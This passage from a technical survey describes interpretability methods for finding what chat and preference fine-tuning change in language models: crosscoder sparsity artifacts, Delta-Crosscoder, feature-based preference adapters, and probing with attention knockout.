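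Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that many features classified as chat-only, which look like concepts that chat training created, also exist in the base model. The misclassification comes from the L1 penalty, which keeps the dictionary sparse by adding $f_j(x)\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big)$ to the training loss for each feature.

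Complete shrinkage occurs when the penalty reduces a feature that is weak in the base model to zero. Suppose a feature has strength $a$ in one model, the crosscoder reconstructs it with strength $z$, and the penalty has weight $\lambda$. The total loss is $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $a$ is less than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, a strength of 3 in the chat model shrinks to 2.5, but a strength of 0.4 in the base model shrinks to 0, so the feature looks exclusive to the chat model.

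Latent decoupling splits a shared concept into separate features for the two models. One shared feature with strength $f$ and decoder vectors of length 1 adds $f(1 + 1) = 2f$ to the crosscoder's penalty. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are always active together add $f + f$, the same amount. The penalty therefore does not favor representing the concept as shared.

Minder and colleagues detect both problems by testing how well a supposedly chat-only feature explains the base model's activations. For each model, they find the multiple of the feature's contribution that best fits the activations, then divide the base model's multiple by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. After complete shrinkage, the missing feature shows up in the part of the base activation that the crosscoder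 failed to reconstruct, while after latent decoupling it shows up in the reconstruction, because other features have replaced it.

Most of the 3,176 features that a crosscoder with the L1 penalty labelled chat-only in the middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B failed these checks. The researchers then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch and doesn't penalise the size of decoder vectors. A shared feature takes up only one of these places, while two separate features would take up two. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed the checks.

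The surviving features were easy to interpret. Some respond to harmful requests, false claims by the user, or instructions about answer length. One responds to personal questions addressed to the model. Its activation reached 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?".

To test whether such features affect the output, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features with the highest $\Delta_j$ in the new crosscoder. They added the chat model's version of these features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Near the start of the response, adding the higher-scoring half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, measured by KL divergence, while adding the other half closed 6%. Over full responses, however, adding the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct closed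 slightly more of the gap than adding the whole dictionary.

About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the chat template's markers. Using the chat model's states only at these markers, and the base model's everywhere else, worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the top half of the features. Much of the difference between the models is therefore in states that come after the user's message and can carry information from it.

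Since Gemma's chat model went through several training stages, the features may come from SFT rather than preference fine-tuning. The crosscoder also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now responds to different text. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* notes that two checkpoints may split the same text into different tokens. Unless researchers align the tokens, the mismatch alone can activate different features.

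### Finding small changes

BatchTopK crosscoders can still miss small changes, because they use most of their features to reconstruct what the two models share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the dictionary for differences and add a loss for reconstructing them:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\|(h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{base}}) - (D^{\text{tuned}} - D^{\text{base}})\, z_\Delta\big\|^2.$$

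Here $z_\Delta$ contains the strengths of the reserved features, and the columns of $D^{\text{tuned}}$ and $D^{\text{base}}$ are their decoder vectors. Shared features can't reduce this loss. The training text includes responses generated by each model, which makes differences in behaviour more prominent.

Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on 10 models with known, narrow changes, such as a false belief about baking or a habit of giving risky financial advice. They counted a success if steering with one of the top features changed the relevant behaviour and the texts that activated that feature fit the training. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all 10 models, compared with six for the best earlier crosscoder and four or five for ordinary BatchTopK versions. When they compared a model with an identical copy, the method found no model-specific features, so it doesn't seem to produce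 false differences.

The experiments on the 10 models don't test ordinary preference fine-tuning, which has broader effects and no known list of features to recover. In the steering results, adding one feature made an untuned model endorse the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. This shows that the untuned model responds to the added vector, but not that it already held the belief.

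### Preference optimization through interpretable features

A feature dictionary can also be used to train a model. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) froze Google's Gemma 2 chat models and trained a small adapter to strengthen or weaken features in one layer. They trained it on a public preference dataset with SimPO, a method similar to DPO that uses no reference model. Because the adapter could change the model only through features with text descriptions, the researchers could see which kinds of features it used.

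A language model classified features as "style", such as punctuation and list formatting, or "alignment", such as honesty and safety. In the 2-billion-parameter model, training raised style features from about 19% to 50% of the active features and lowered alignment features from about 23% to 13%. The adapter's changes to each group were then cancelled separately to measure that group's contribution.

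| Preference loss | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| With the trained adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Changes to alignment features cancelled | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Changes to style features cancelled | 5.12 | 3.21 |

Cancelling the style changes did much more damage, especially in the smaller model. This supports Ferrao and colleagues' claim that the adapter met the preference objective largely by changing presentation. The labels are only moderately reliable, though, and the two groups differ in size.

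The adapter also may not represent ordinary preference fine-tuning well. It lowered the loss but made the text much worse. The 9-billion-parameter model's win rate on open-ended requests fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 75.7% to zero. With full SimPO training, the same model's GSM8K accuracy was 77.8%. The adapter's heavy use of style features may therefore result partly from limiting the training to one layer's features.

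The experiment also bears on whether preference training amounts to adding one vector. Ferrao and colleagues found that the adapter, whose changes depend on the text, lowered the preference loss more than fixed steering vectors did. The best change varied with the context even when much of the reward concerned style.

### Which tokens the information came from

Probes and feature dictionaries describe what the state at a position contains, but they don't trace which tokens that information came from. In the Bobby Moore example, suppose a probe can read "Komšić" from the state at the last position both before and after DPO. Before training, an attention head there might read the name directly from the passage. After training, it might read the name from the question mark's position, where an earlier layer has already placed it. If the state at the last position is the same in both cases, the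 probe and the dictionary will give the same results even though the route has changed.

A changed feature is just as ambiguous, because a feature for false claims by the user might become stronger without any attention head attending more to the claim.

Combining a probe with attention knockout could help show whether DPO changes how the last position gets information from the passage. Researchers could train a probe for the passage's name on the SFT checkpoint, confirm that it transfers to the DPO checkpoint, and then block the last position's attention to the passage in both. A larger fall in the probe's accuracy after DPO would suggest that the last position depended more on reading the passage directly. Blocking its attention to the question mark instead would test the indirect route through that token.
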